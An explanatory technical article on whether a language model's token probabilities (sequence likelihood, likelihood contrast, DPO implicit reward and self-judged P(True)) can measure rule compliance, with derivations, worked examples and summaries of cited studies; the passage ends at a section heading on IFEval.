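# Can a Language Model's Own Token Probabilities Measure Whether It Followed a Rule?

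## What token probabilities are, and what "followed the rule" can mean

A language model is a program that continues a prompt one piece of text, or token, at a time. Before writing each token, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Users often put rules in the prompt, such as "use no commas", "answer in French" or "be honest"; a set of such principles is called a constitution. A short script can check a response for commas, but checking for honesty usually requires a person to read and judge the response, which is slow, or a second model, which makes its own errors. Because the model already computes token probabilities as it writes, researchers have tried to use them to measure compliance, in four main ways. How well this can work depends a good deal on what we mean by "followed the rule".

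### From tokens to the probability of a response

The pieces are tokens: words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A neural network turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, its hidden representation. A last layer converts that list into one raw score for every entry in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax rescales the raw scores so that they are positive and add up to 1. Those are the next-token probabilities. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x under a model π is then a product, which Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, write out in full:

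π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

Each factor depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. Suppose a user asks how to say "thank you very much", the prompt contains the rule "answer in French", and the response is "Merci beaucoup!", which this model splits into three tokens. If their probabilities are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the response has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. Over hundreds of tokens, such products get very close to zero, so practitioners add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. In this example the sum, called the log-likelihood, is −0.69 − 0.22 − 0.11 = −1.02. A log-likelihood is never above zero, and values closer to zero mean a more probable response.

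The 0.36 is the probability of the exact string "Merci beaucoup!". "Merci mille fois!" also follows the rule, and any probability assigned to it is unavailable to "Merci beaucoup!", so a low figure does not by itself indicate a violation. Token-level figures also can't be matched by position across models. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash divide text into tokens differently, as *LLMbench* (2026) points out, so position 26 in one model's output may cover different text from position 26 in the other's.

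A model can also compute these probabilities for text it did not write. Given the text, it assigns a probability to the token that appears at each position. Two of the four scores depend on this.

### The four scores

The simplest score is the sequence log-likelihood, log π(y|x), where x includes the rule. *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* (Heo, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tests both this score and perplexity as signals of whether a model followed an instruction. Perplexity averages over the tokens so that long responses do not automatically look worse. For the three tokens above it is 1.41, and lower means more probable. Computing either score takes one model and the token probabilities it already produces while writing the response.

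The likelihood contrast compares the same response y under two prompts, one with the rule c and one without it: log π(y|x, c) − log π(y|x). Suppose removing the rule lowers the probability of "Merci" from 0.5 to 0.05 but leaves the other two tokens' probabilities unchanged, since "beaucoup" is likely after "Merci" under either prompt. The contrast is then log 10, or about 2.3, and all of it comes from the first token. *Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) computes this contrast token by token for prompts with many rules, deleting one rule at a time. A positive value means the rule made the token more probable, and a value near zero means it made little difference to that token. A negative value is harder to interpret, because the token may violate the rule or deleting the rule may have shifted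 the model's predictions in some unrelated way. The second prompt can also contain different rules. *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information* (Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues, 2024) compares one response under several constitutions, some of them built from the opposites of the principles. Every version of the contrast requires an interface that can score a supplied text under a chosen prompt.

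The implicit reward comes from training on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that trains a language model on such pairs by making the better response more probable relative to the worse one. After training, the implicit reward of a response y to a prompt x is β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). Here π is the trained model, π_ref is the reference model, usually the one that training started from, and β is a positive constant that controls how far the trained model may drift from the reference model. If the trained model gives "Merci beaucoup!" a probability of 0.36, the reference model gives it 0.12, and β is 0.1, the implicit reward is 0.1 × log 3, about 0.11. An explicit reward model instead has an extra output layer that produces the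 score directly. The implicit reward requires token probabilities from both models and preference labels collected before training. The formula contains no rule, so a rule can affect the reward only through the prompt or through the criteria people used to choose the better responses.

To get the self-judgement probability, or P(True), one asks the model a question and reads the probability of the answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False, and took the probability of "(A)". Heo and colleagues changed the options to "(A) Follow instructions" and "(B) Not follow instructions". They also used a normalised form, p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)), because some probability always goes to tokens other than A and B. With 0.6 on A and 0.2 on B, the plain score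 is 0.6 and the normalised score is 0.75. Either score requires only one more query and the probability of one or two tokens.

The log-likelihood, the contrast and the implicit reward are all calculated from the response's own tokens, while self-judgement is calculated from a reply to a question about the response. The scoring model may or may not have written the response. In the experiments by Zheng and colleagues, a small "student" model writes the responses and a frozen "teacher" model scores them.

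### Compliance, cause and belief

If one of these scores is high, someone might draw any of three separate conclusions: that the response complies with the rule, that the rule caused the response to be as it is, or that the model believes the response complies.

Whether a text complies with a rule depends only on the text and the rule, not on how the text was produced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) illustrates this with the series 2, 4, 6, 8, 10. If the rule is "add 2", then continuing with 12, 14, 16 accords with it and continuing with 13, 19, 20 does not. The continuation 12, 14, 16 would still accord with the rule if a random number generator had printed it by chance.

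The causal claim requires that the rule helped produce the response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* distinguishes behaviour guided by a rule, which the rule can explain, from behaviour that is merely regular. The summary on PhilPapers' *rule following* page lists two features of rules, that having one can help to produce and explain an action and that the action can accord with it or fail to. Many philosophers also require an intention to follow the rule or some acceptance of it. A difference between two log-likelihoods can't settle whether a model has anything of that kind, but it can address the less demanding, counterfactual question of whether this response would have been as probable without the rule.

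Kadavath and colleagues say that P(True) indicates whether a model "believes" a response is valid if the model's true-or-false answers are right more often than chance, and especially if its probabilities match how often it is right. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports evidence against treating this as self-knowledge. Models were no better at predicting whether their own answers were correct than whether another model's were, though using a stronger model did help. Kadavath and colleagues had found their two models "somewhat better" at predicting which questions they themselves could answer, but they also note that a model typically has no explicit way to tell tokens it wrote from tokens somebody else supplied. It is probably safer to read P(True) as a model's assessment of a text it happens to have written than as self-knowledge.

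One of the three claims can be true of a response while another is false. Suppose the rule is "answer in French" and the user writes in French. The model replies in French, as it would have done without the rule. The response complies, but the rule had no effect and the contrast is close to zero. Now suppose the user writes in English and the model answers "Merci beaucoup, and have a lovely day!" This response breaks the rule, even though the rule plainly caused the first half and the contrast summed over all the tokens could be large and positive. If the model then assigns a probability of 0.9 to "(A) Follow instructions", the claims about cause and belief are true, but the claim about compliance is false.

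A score meant to measure whether a response followed a rule can also reflect the response's quality. Heo and colleagues describe a request to summarise the solar system without naming any planets. "Objects in space around a star" is a poor summary that obeys the rule, while a clear, informative sentence that mentions Earth and Mars breaks it. They asked the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model to state, from 0 to 9, its confidence that responses had followed their instructions. Its average was 7.0 for low-quality responses that complied and 7.4 for high-quality responses that did not. These were stated numbers, not token probabilities, but nothing in how the four scores are constructed prevents them from mixing quality with compliance too.

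### Ranking well and being calibrated

To find out how good a score is, researchers take responses whose compliance they already know and ask two things of it.

One test of a score is whether it ranks compliant responses above non-compliant ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen compliant response scores higher than a randomly chosen non-compliant one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

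The other is calibration, which is how closely the scores match actual rates of compliance. If the scores are well calibrated, about 80% of the responses that score 0.8 comply. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the responses into bins by score, finds the gap in each bin between the average score and the share that complied, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of responses in its bin. An ECE of zero is best. P(True) is already in the form of a probability, but a sequence log-likelihood such as −1.02 has to be converted into a probability of compliance before its calibration can be measured.

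Four made-up responses are enough to show that the two measures can disagree completely:

| Response | Complies? | Score P | Score Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 2 | yes | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 3 | no | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 4 | no | 0.96 | 0.50 |

Score P ranks every compliant response above every noncompliant one, so its AUROC is 1. But it averages 0.975 on a set in which only half the responses comply, so its ECE is 0.475 if all four fall in one bin. Score Q is 0.5 for every response, so it doesn't distinguish between them (AUROC 0.5), but its ECE is zero because exactly half of them comply.

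One score can separate true statements from false ones better than another and still be worse calibrated. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tested several scores on statements known to be true or false. This is a test of factual truth rather than rule-following, but it uses the same measures. On the English statements, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.72 and an ECE of 0.48, while maximum sequence probability had an AUROC of only 0.55 but an ECE of 0.12. Some of perplexity's poor calibration may come from rescaling unbounded scores to between 0 and 1. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Srey and colleagues used ten bins of equal width, whereas Kadavath and colleagues used ten with equal numbers of predictions in each, so ECE figures from different papers are only roughly comparable.

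Work on the implicit reward mostly reports ranking accuracy instead, which is the share of preference pairs in which the better response gets the higher reward. Ranking accuracy is similar to AUROC but less demanding, because it only compares responses to the same prompt.

### Why anyone wants such a score, and who can compute it

The contrast and P(True) are attractive mainly because they need no labelled examples and no second model acting as judge. Fränken and colleagues suppose that a model that has only been pretrained already has a weak statistical link between a principle and behaviour that follows it, and they use the contrast to strengthen that link without preference labels or demonstrations. A score computed from the response's own tokens also gives a value for each token, whereas a judge typically gives one verdict on the whole response. When the prompt contains several rules,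 Zheng and colleagues get a separate value for each rule at each token, which takes one extra scoring run per rule. A usable P(True) could also flag doubtful responses for human review, which Heo and colleagues have in mind for settings such as psychological counselling.

Not every score has all of these advantages. The implicit reward needs both preference labels and a reference model, and P(True) gives one number per response. The advantage of needing no external grader can also be partial. Zheng and colleagues use no external grader while the student learns from the teacher, but they had previously trained the teacher with rewards from programs and model judges that checked its compliance.

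The practical obstacle is getting access to the probabilities. Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights can compute all of them, and serving software such as vLLM has extensions that return log-probabilities for the prompt as well as the output, according to *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026). Commercial services offer less access, and it is shrinking. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI has dropped log-probabilities for its reasoning models. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini returned them in version 2.5 Pro but stopped with 3.0 Pro, and that Anthropic's Claude has never returned them.

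Some closed services return probabilities for the tokens a model generates but not for text the user supplies, which rules out the contrast and the implicit reward. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) describes a fallback used on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which is to ask a yes-or-no question and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token of the reply. The paper describes this as weaker than scoring the text itself, and a few cases were lost because "yes" or "no" was missing from the service's short list of top tokens. Probabilities can also be estimated by sampling many responses, but this is less efficient than a single pass, as *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) notes. Much of the experimental evidence therefore comes from small open models. Heo and colleagues tested no model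 larger than 13 billion parameters, and the main comparison by Razin and colleagues included none larger than 8 billion.

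## What the mathematics says each score measures

The definition of the self-judgement probability doesn't link it to the probability of the response, so only experiments can show how closely it tracks compliance. For the other three scores, a little algebra shows what a high value means.

Take the sequence log-likelihood first. Let a be the chance that the model complies when the prompt contains the user's request x and the rule c. The probability of a compliant response y is a multiplied by the share of the model's compliant responses that consist of exactly that text. In logarithms:

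log π(y|x, c) = log a + log P(y | complies, x, c)

Only the first term concerns compliance, and it is the same for every compliant response to the prompt. Their scores differ only because of the second term, which measures how typical the wording is among compliant responses. For a response that breaks the rule, the first term is log(1 − a) instead of log a, and the second term measures how typical the wording is among non-compliant responses. A response that breaks the rule in common wording can therefore score higher than one that follows it in rare wording, even if the model usually complies.

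Subtracting the log-likelihood of the same response without the rule removes much of this effect, because an odd phrase is unlikely under both prompts. The difference, called the likelihood contrast, measures exactly how much adding the rule changes the response's log-likelihood, which is not the same as whether the response follows the rule.

### The contrast as a guess about the prompt

In a guessing game, one person tosses a fair coin and, if it lands heads, adds the rule c to the prompt. The model writes a response y. A second person sees only the request x and the response, and judges how likely it is that the prompt contained the rule.

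Bayes' rule gives the answer. There are two ways to write the probability that the prompt contains the rule and the model writes y. One is the chance of the rule times the chance of y given the rule, P(c|x) · π(y|x, c). The other is the chance of y times the chance of the rule given y, π(y|x) · P(c|x, y). Setting the two equal, rearranging and taking logarithms gives

log π(y|x, c) − log π(y|x) = log [ P(c|x, y) / P(c|x) ]

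The left side is the contrast. The right side is the log of the factor by which reading the response raises the probability that the rule was in the prompt. This is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between rule and response. *PMIScore* (2026) defines PMI as the log of how much more likely two things are to occur together than if they were independent, and mutual information as the average PMI over all pairs. Fränken and colleagues train a model to raise a lower bound on mutual information.

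One detail affects the numbers. In this derivation π(y|x) is an average over both sides of the coin, whereas researchers often compute it from a prompt that simply leaves the rule out. The argument then works with odds instead of probabilities. With a fair coin, the chance that the rule was present and the model wrote y is ½ · π(y|x, c), the chance that it was absent and the model wrote y is ½ · π(y|x), and the ratio of the two is the odds that the rule was there. In general:

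log-odds of the rule after reading y = log-odds before + [ log π(y|x, c) − log π(y|x) ]

The contrast cannot exceed log 2 (about 0.69) in the averaged version, because a probability of 0.5 can at most double, but it has no upper limit in the odds version. In both versions, a high contrast means that the rule is easy to recognise from the response.

If the model being scored wrote the response in such a game, the guess is perfectly calibrated about the prompt. But among responses with a guess of 0.89, the share that obey the rule could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

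### A one-word answer about the Moon

Suppose the rule is "answer in one word" and the user asks whether the Moon is bigger than the Earth. The log-likelihoods in this table are invented. The last column is the guesser's probability that the rule was in the prompt, starting from even odds.

| Response | Obeys the rule? | Log-likelihood with the rule | Log-likelihood without it | Contrast | Probability the rule was present |
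|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No." | yes | −0.4 | −2.5 | +2.1 | 0.89 |
| "No, the Moon is smaller." | no | −3.0 | −1.2 | −1.8 | 0.14 |
| "Nope." | yes | −7.0 | −8.0 | +1.0 | 0.73 |
| "One word: the Moon is smaller than the Earth." | no | −6.0 | −11.0 | +5.0 | 0.99 |

The first two rows have the scores one would hope for. "Nope." obeys the rule as fully as "No." but has less than half the contrast, because in this example the rule makes "No." about eight times as probable and "Nope." less than three times as probable. The last response is nine words long and plainly breaks the rule, but it scores highest because it mentions the rule. A model would hardly ever open with "One word:" unless somebody had asked for one word, so the guesser is right to be 99% sure that the rule was there.

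The plain log-likelihood does no better. With the rule in the prompt, both breaches score higher (−3.0 and −6.0) than "Nope." (−7.0). Each score has an AUROC of 0.5 on these four responses.

A log-likelihood of −6.0 means that the model writes the troublesome response about once in 400 attempts, so it is unlikely to matter to someone who scores a single ordinary response. It is a greater concern for anyone who samples many responses and keeps the one with the highest contrast, or who trains a model to raise the contrast. A thousand samples have about a 92% chance of including it at least once.

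The model would be polite even without the rule "do not insult the user", so "No, the Moon is smaller." might have a log-likelihood of −1.2 with or without it. The contrast is then zero despite full compliance, as with the French reply to a user who already wrote in French, and the guesser's estimate stays at 0.5. "Without wishing to insult you, no" would probably score much higher, for the same reason that "One word:" did. A compliant response normally scores zero under this rule, but a zero under the one-word rule would count against the response, so no single cut-off works for both rules.

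### When the contrast would measure compliance

In an idealised case, the contrast separates compliance from breach perfectly for any one rule. Suppose that adding the rule removes every response that breaks it and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. If the model complies with probability b without the rule, adding the rule makes each compliant response 1/b times as probable. Every compliant response then has a contrast of −log b, and every breach has a contrast of minus infinity. The compliant score would still differ between rules: about 2.3 if the model complies 10% of the time without the rule, and 0.001 if it complies 99.9% of the time.

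An instruction in a prompt conditions the model on a sentence that asks for compliance, whereas a filter would condition it on the fact that its response complies. The instruction can change the wording, tone and opening of a response in ways that have nothing to do with the rule. In the Moon example, adding the rule to the prompt makes a response that breaks it about 150 times as probable, although a filter would exclude that response.

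The same gap appears in work on correct answers. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares a token's probability given that the solution will succeed with its probability given that the solution will fail. By Bayes' rule, the log-ratio of the two equals the change in the log-odds of success when the model picks that token, so it would rank tokens correctly. Researchers can't observe those two distributions, so they compare the token's probability with a helpful text in the prompt to its probability with an unhelpful one. The resulting ratio has the same form but isn't guaranteed to rank tokens correctly, because the two texts may also differ in length, in formatting or in the values they reveal. *Localizing Credit at the Divergence* (2026) also derives that a token ideally deserves credit exactly when it raises the chance of eventual success.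 It argues that a model with the correct answer in its prompt fails to assign credit this way on benchmarks with very short answers.

The choice of comparison prompt also affects the score. Kadasi, Upperwal and Singh (2026), in *Task-Specificity Score*, point out that averaging a response's probability over all possible instructions is intractable. They approximate that average by having a model write four alternative instructions for the same input, without seeing the response, and averaging the response's likelihood over those. A low score means the response would suit many instructions, as when a factual answer fits both "answer the question" and "summarize the passage". They use the score to select training examples, and they warn that alternatives that are too easy to tell apart from the real instruction inflate it. In the Moon example, "No." would score high against "answer in a full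 sentence" and very low against "be brief", though it follows the one-word rule either way.

A measure of association can still stand in for something else. *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (Goel, 2023) divides the probability of an answer given the question by its probability after a bare question mark, then picks the answer with the highest ratio. The idea comes from schemes that reward people in a crowd for answers that are more common than expected. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that includes many popular misconceptions, this method raised the accuracy of GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 models by up to 24 percentage points over standard baselines, though some categories of question did not benefit. Goel argues that the ratio compensates for how common an answer is in general. For example, Amsterdam is a likely guess for almost any question about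 a Dutch city, while The Hague is not, so a question about the seat of government raises the probability of The Hague by a larger factor. This result concerns factual truth, with the model choosing from a list. The ratio would help with rules to the extent that breaches, like misconceptions, are likely whatever the prompt. The "One word:" response is unlikely without the rule, so dividing by its baseline makes the error worse.

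### Token by token

Since a log-likelihood is a sum over tokens, so is the contrast:

contrast = Σₜ [ log π(yₜ | x, c, y₍<ₜ₎) − log π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) ]

Here yₜ is the token at position t and y₍<ₜ₎ is all the tokens before it. In the guessing game, each term is the change in the guesser's log-odds after reading one more token. The +5.0 for the last response in the table might, with invented numbers, consist of +3.5 for "One", +1.9 for "word", +0.3 for the colon, and −0.7 for the seven remaining words together. The guesser is already 97% sure after the first token. The seven words that break the rule barely lower the score because a long answer after "One word:" is unlikely with or without the rule in the prompt, and the subtraction cancels most of the effect of that low probability.

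In favourable cases, the token values show where the violation is. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, asked the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and it wrote one that included n. They added the feedback "Don't include n." to the prompt and recomputed the probabilities of the original answer. The log-ratio was negative at the mistake and around zero over most of the answer, although the prompt contained no corrected version. The feedback is in effect a rule that the model can break with a couple of tokens.

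Hübotter and colleagues use these token values for training, in a method they call self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). The model writes an answer, receives feedback such as an error message or the correct solution, and rescores the answer with the feedback in the prompt. Training then shifts the model towards the tokens that became more probable. The training signal is the token-level contrast with feedback z in place of the rule.

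Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, worked out what this signal measures. They prove that each token's value is the change it makes to the log-probability of the feedback, and that the values add up over the response to the PMI between response and feedback. The proof needs an assumption, which they call posterior compatibility: the model's predictions with the feedback and without it must come from a single consistent joint distribution over responses and feedback. Nothing in training guarantees this. A model's predictions without the feedback might not be any weighted average of its predictions with the various kinds of feedback it could have received, and then the model implies no coherent probability of the feedback for the tokens to change. (The odds version of the guessing game avoids the problem for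 a single rule, because the coin supplies the joint distribution, but it also gives up any claim about what the model itself "expects" the prompt to contain.)

Shen and colleagues tested the assumption on two models, using 100 multiple-choice questions in materials science for each. For each question, they told the model in turn that the answer was A, B, C and D, and recorded its probabilities for the four letters each time. They then checked whether the model's probabilities without a hint were a weighted average of those four sets. The probabilities matched a weighted average to within 0.001 on every question for Qwen3-8B and on 80% for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. This is weak support for the assumption, because nearly any set of probabilities over four letters would pass the test if each hint makes the model almost certain of the hinted letter. The test also covers only the answer letter, as Shen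 and colleagues stress, and no position in the middle of a response.

More worryingly, they found that the signal was almost uniformly high on a programming problem about binary strings. An import statement and the filler phrase "To solve this problem efficiently" received as much credit as the choice of algorithm. This is consistent with Bayes' rule, because any token that a model is more likely to write after seeing good feedback is evidence of good feedback, whether or not it helps solve the problem.

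Shen and colleagues' correction, called CREDIT, scores the same response with the same feedback after replacing the problem with an unrelated one from the training batch. If a token is just as probable after the unrelated problem, its credit was not specific to the original problem. CREDIT multiplies the token's log-probability after the unrelated problem by a fraction λ and subtracts the result from the token's value. With λ at 0.1 and one unrelated problem per response, the average score over four science subjects and a tool-use test rose from 66.0 with SDPO to 67.0 for Qwen3-8B, and from 63.8 to 68.2 for OLMo. Reinforcement learning from a pass-or-fail reward reached 58.4 and 54.6, respectively. On recent programming problems, Qwen3-8B improved from 48.1% to 49.8%. The gain for Qwen3-8B is small. The largest single gain was from 42.0 to 54.1, for OLMo in biology, but the 95% interval around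 each figure extends more than 11 points in either direction. Raising λ above 0.1 made programming results steadily worse. Shen and colleagues tested only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and they note that pairing feedback with an unrelated problem may produce prompts unlike any the model normally receives.

The correction may not help to measure compliance. It discounts whatever the rule makes likely across questions, so it would probably give less credit to filler such as "One word:", which suits the one-word rule whatever the question. But compliance with a rule about form is also similar across questions. A model told to answer in French will use French words in reply to almost any question, so the correction would discount much of the French too.

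Other experiments with the same kind of signal have had mixed results, and Bayes' rule helps explain several of them. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) reports that the log-ratio penalises expressions of uncertainty and self-correction, even where they lead to the correct answer. A writer who already has the solution seldom needs to hesitate, so hesitation is evidence that the solution was not in the prompt. In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026), training still succeeded after the experimenters replaced the problem's solution with a worked solution to a different problem. Part of the signal must therefore come from having any worked solution in the prompt. Adding a rule could have a similar side effect, and a comparison with an empty prompt would not separate it from the effect of the rule's content. *Self-Distillation Zero*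 (2026), by contrast, found that the signal was well targeted in wrong answers. When a version of the model was told only whether an answer was right or wrong, its disagreement was concentrated on a small share of the tokens, such as those of a faulty argument from symmetry.

Nguyen and colleagues directly tested whether the contrast separates right solutions from wrong ones. On problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, an outside model wrote one helpful and one misleading explanation for each solution by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The difference in likelihood under the two explanations, averaged over the solution's tokens, had an AUROC of 0.505, or 0.474 after an adjustment for length. An outside judge with the same inputs picked the better solution about 94% of the time, so the inputs did contain the information needed. Adding the token scores to training lowered final accuracy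 to between 24.2% and 33.9%, compared with 64.2% for training on outcomes alone. In biology, with Qwen3-8B and the correct answer as the added text, the AUROC was 0.924 with the model's thinking mode off and 0.813 with it on. Much of the gap between the mathematics and biology results may arise because the added text in biology named the answer letter and the response ended in a letter, but the model, the subject and the training method also differed.

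Nguyen and colleagues also compared the likelihood of each solution with and without the helpful explanation. This contrast averaged −0.050 per token for incorrect solutions and −0.033 for correct ones. Both averages are negative because of a property of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the distributions are identical. Averaged over responses that a model writes without the added text, the contrast equals minus the KL divergence between its predictions without the text and with it. Averaged over responses written with the text, the contrast equals a KL divergence, with no minus sign. The sign of an average contrast can therefore depend on which prompt produced the responses, regardless of their quality.

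### Where the implicit reward comes from

The implicit reward is also a log-ratio of two probabilities of the same response, but these come from two different models given the same prompt. The guessing game applies here too, and log(π/π_ref) is the amount by which a response shifts the log-odds that the trained model wrote it rather than the reference model. The trained model gives "Merci beaucoup!" a probability of 0.36 and the reference model gives it 0.12, so seeing that response triples the odds that the trained model wrote it. Interpreting this log-ratio as a reward requires a further argument, which Rafailov and colleagues built on a standard result from reinforcement learning.

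Suppose some function r(x, y) gives the true reward of each response. Training looks for a model π that earns a high reward without moving far from the reference model, so for each prompt it maximises

average of r(x, y) over responses from π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL term is the average, over responses from π, of log(π/π_ref). Now define a new distribution that multiplies each reference probability by the exponential of the reward:

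π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting the definition of π\* into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term does not depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π\* and negative otherwise, so π\* is the model that maximizes the objective.

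Using π\* directly is impractical, because Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues instead solve the definition for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [ π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

DPO then uses the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to y₂ is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A difference of 0 gives 50% and a difference of 1 gives 73%. The term β log Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels, leaving only probabilities that the two models can compute. DPO adjusts π to make the labelled preferences as probable as possible under this formula. The trained model then provides β log(π/π_ref), which is r(x, y) without the term β log Z(x).

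### Scores for different prompts have no common zero

The missing term does no harm when comparing two responses to the same prompt, but it matters a good deal for judging whether a single response followed a rule.

Rafailov and colleagues show that two reward functions predict the same preferences and lead to the same optimal model if they differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Comparing pairs of responses to one prompt therefore can't determine that amount, however many pairs there are. DPO fixes it by convention, using the equivalent reward function for which Z(x) equals 1. A response then scores zero when it is equally probable under the trained model and the reference model.

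For example, suppose β is 1 and each of two prompts has only two possible responses, both with a reference probability of 0.5. At the first prompt, both responses break the rule, and their true rewards are 1 and 0. At the second, both comply, and their true rewards are 5 and 4. The gap is one point at each prompt, so the optimal model gives the better response a probability of 0.73 and the worse one 0.27 in both cases. The implicit rewards are therefore +0.38 and −0.62 at both prompts. They rank the responses correctly within each prompt, but they place the better rule-breaking response a full point above the worse compliant one, even though their true rewards are 1 and 4.

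For this reason, ranking accuracy is a sensible test of an implicit reward. A fixed threshold, or an AUROC that pools responses to many prompts, also penalises the reward for constants it could not have learned. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the implicit reward only within prompts. It samples several responses to each prompt, pairs the response with the highest implicit reward with the one with the lowest, and trains on these new preference pairs.

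### What the derivation takes for granted

The equation for the reward holds for π\*, the exact optimum. A real training run uses a finite number of pairs and steps, so the model it produces only approximates π\*. Rafailov and colleagues prove under mild assumptions that, for any reward function, some model can express it up to the constant for each prompt. The proof does not show that training will find that model. Razin and colleagues examine how poorly the trained model can rank responses.

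The preferences also have to fit the Bradley–Terry model, in which each response has a single score and the probability that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Under this model, if people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, they must prefer A to C 88% of the time. They may well not if they judge A against B on accuracy and B against C on tone. In that case there is no true reward function for the formula to recover, and training produces some compromise.

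Even if both conditions hold exactly, the implicit reward measures only whatever preferences the labels record. In one of Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, a sentiment classifier chose the better of two continuations of a film review, so the implicit reward measured how positive a continuation was. Another experiment used about 170,000 dialogues labelled with human preferences for helpful and harmless replies. Neither set of labels concerned a rule such as "answer in one word", and a preference for full, helpful replies could conflict with that rule. Chen and colleagues call the implicit reward an imperfect proxy for human preferences. They used it to pick the best and worst of a model's own responses, and before they subtracted a length penalty, the best were on average 1,031 characters longer than the worst.

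This objection would not apply to a rule that the labels did reflect. If annotators always preferred the compliant response and had no other preference, the derivation would give a reward for compliance, though still without a common zero between prompts. If annotators also had other preferences, such as for style or detail, the reward would include those too, and the single score would not show how much of it came from the rule.

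### Single tokens and falling likelihoods

DPO compares whole responses, but its log-ratio is a sum over tokens just as the contrast is. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive what each token's share means for the optimal model:

β log [ π\*(token) / π_ref(token) ] = r(token) + V(after) − V(before)

V is the value of a partial response, roughly the reward the optimal model can expect from that point on, minus the penalty for drifting from the reference model. A token has a high value if it is good in itself or improves the prospects of the rest of the response. When summed over a complete response, the V terms cancel except for the value at the start, which depends only on the prompt and plays the same role as β log Z(x) did earlier.

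They illustrate this with a summary of a Reddit post about a job interview, in which they changed the offer from 38,000 for an entry-level position to 250,000 for a management position. They then computed the implicit reward of each token with a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained by DPO. The wrong salary and position stood out, while the other tokens kept similar values. They present this as a qualitative sign and call for larger studies. The result suggests that labels on whole responses can teach a model something about which words were wrong.

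The same work explains a behaviour that looks like a malfunction. One would expect DPO to make preferred responses more probable and rejected ones less so. In practice the likelihood of both often falls during training, while the gap between them grows. The reason is the KL identity that also governs the contrast. Averaged over responses from the reference model, the implicit reward is

average of β log(π/π_ref) = −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π)

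This average over the reference model's responses is zero before training, when the two models are identical, and must be negative once they differ. The preferred responses could still become more likely while the average falls. But common practice, which the original DPO paper recommends for some cases, is to first train the reference model on the preferred responses alone. If the reference model then reproduces the distribution of preferred responses, the average is taken over preferred responses, so their likelihood must fall on average. The conclusion holds less strictly the further the reference model is from that distribution.

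Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues compared runs with and without this preparatory step. The implicit rewards of preferred and rejected responses both declined in runs that included it. In runs that skipped it, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and the rewards of preferred responses stayed above zero.

In a hypothetical case, training lowers the probability of a compliant, preferred response from 0.20 to 0.15 and that of a rejected one from 0.20 to 0.02. With β at 0.1, the implicit rewards are −0.03 and −0.23, so training has produced the ranking given by the labels. But the preferred response has a negative reward because it is less probable than before training. The combined probability of all other, unlabelled responses has risen from 0.60 to 0.83, and those responses may comply with the rule or break it.

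## Tests on rules that a program can check

Algebra can show that the likelihood contrast would give a misleading score to a response such as "One word: the Moon is smaller than the Earth," but not how often real models write such responses. To measure how well the scores work in practice, researchers have tested them on rules that a program can check.

### IFEval and its checkers

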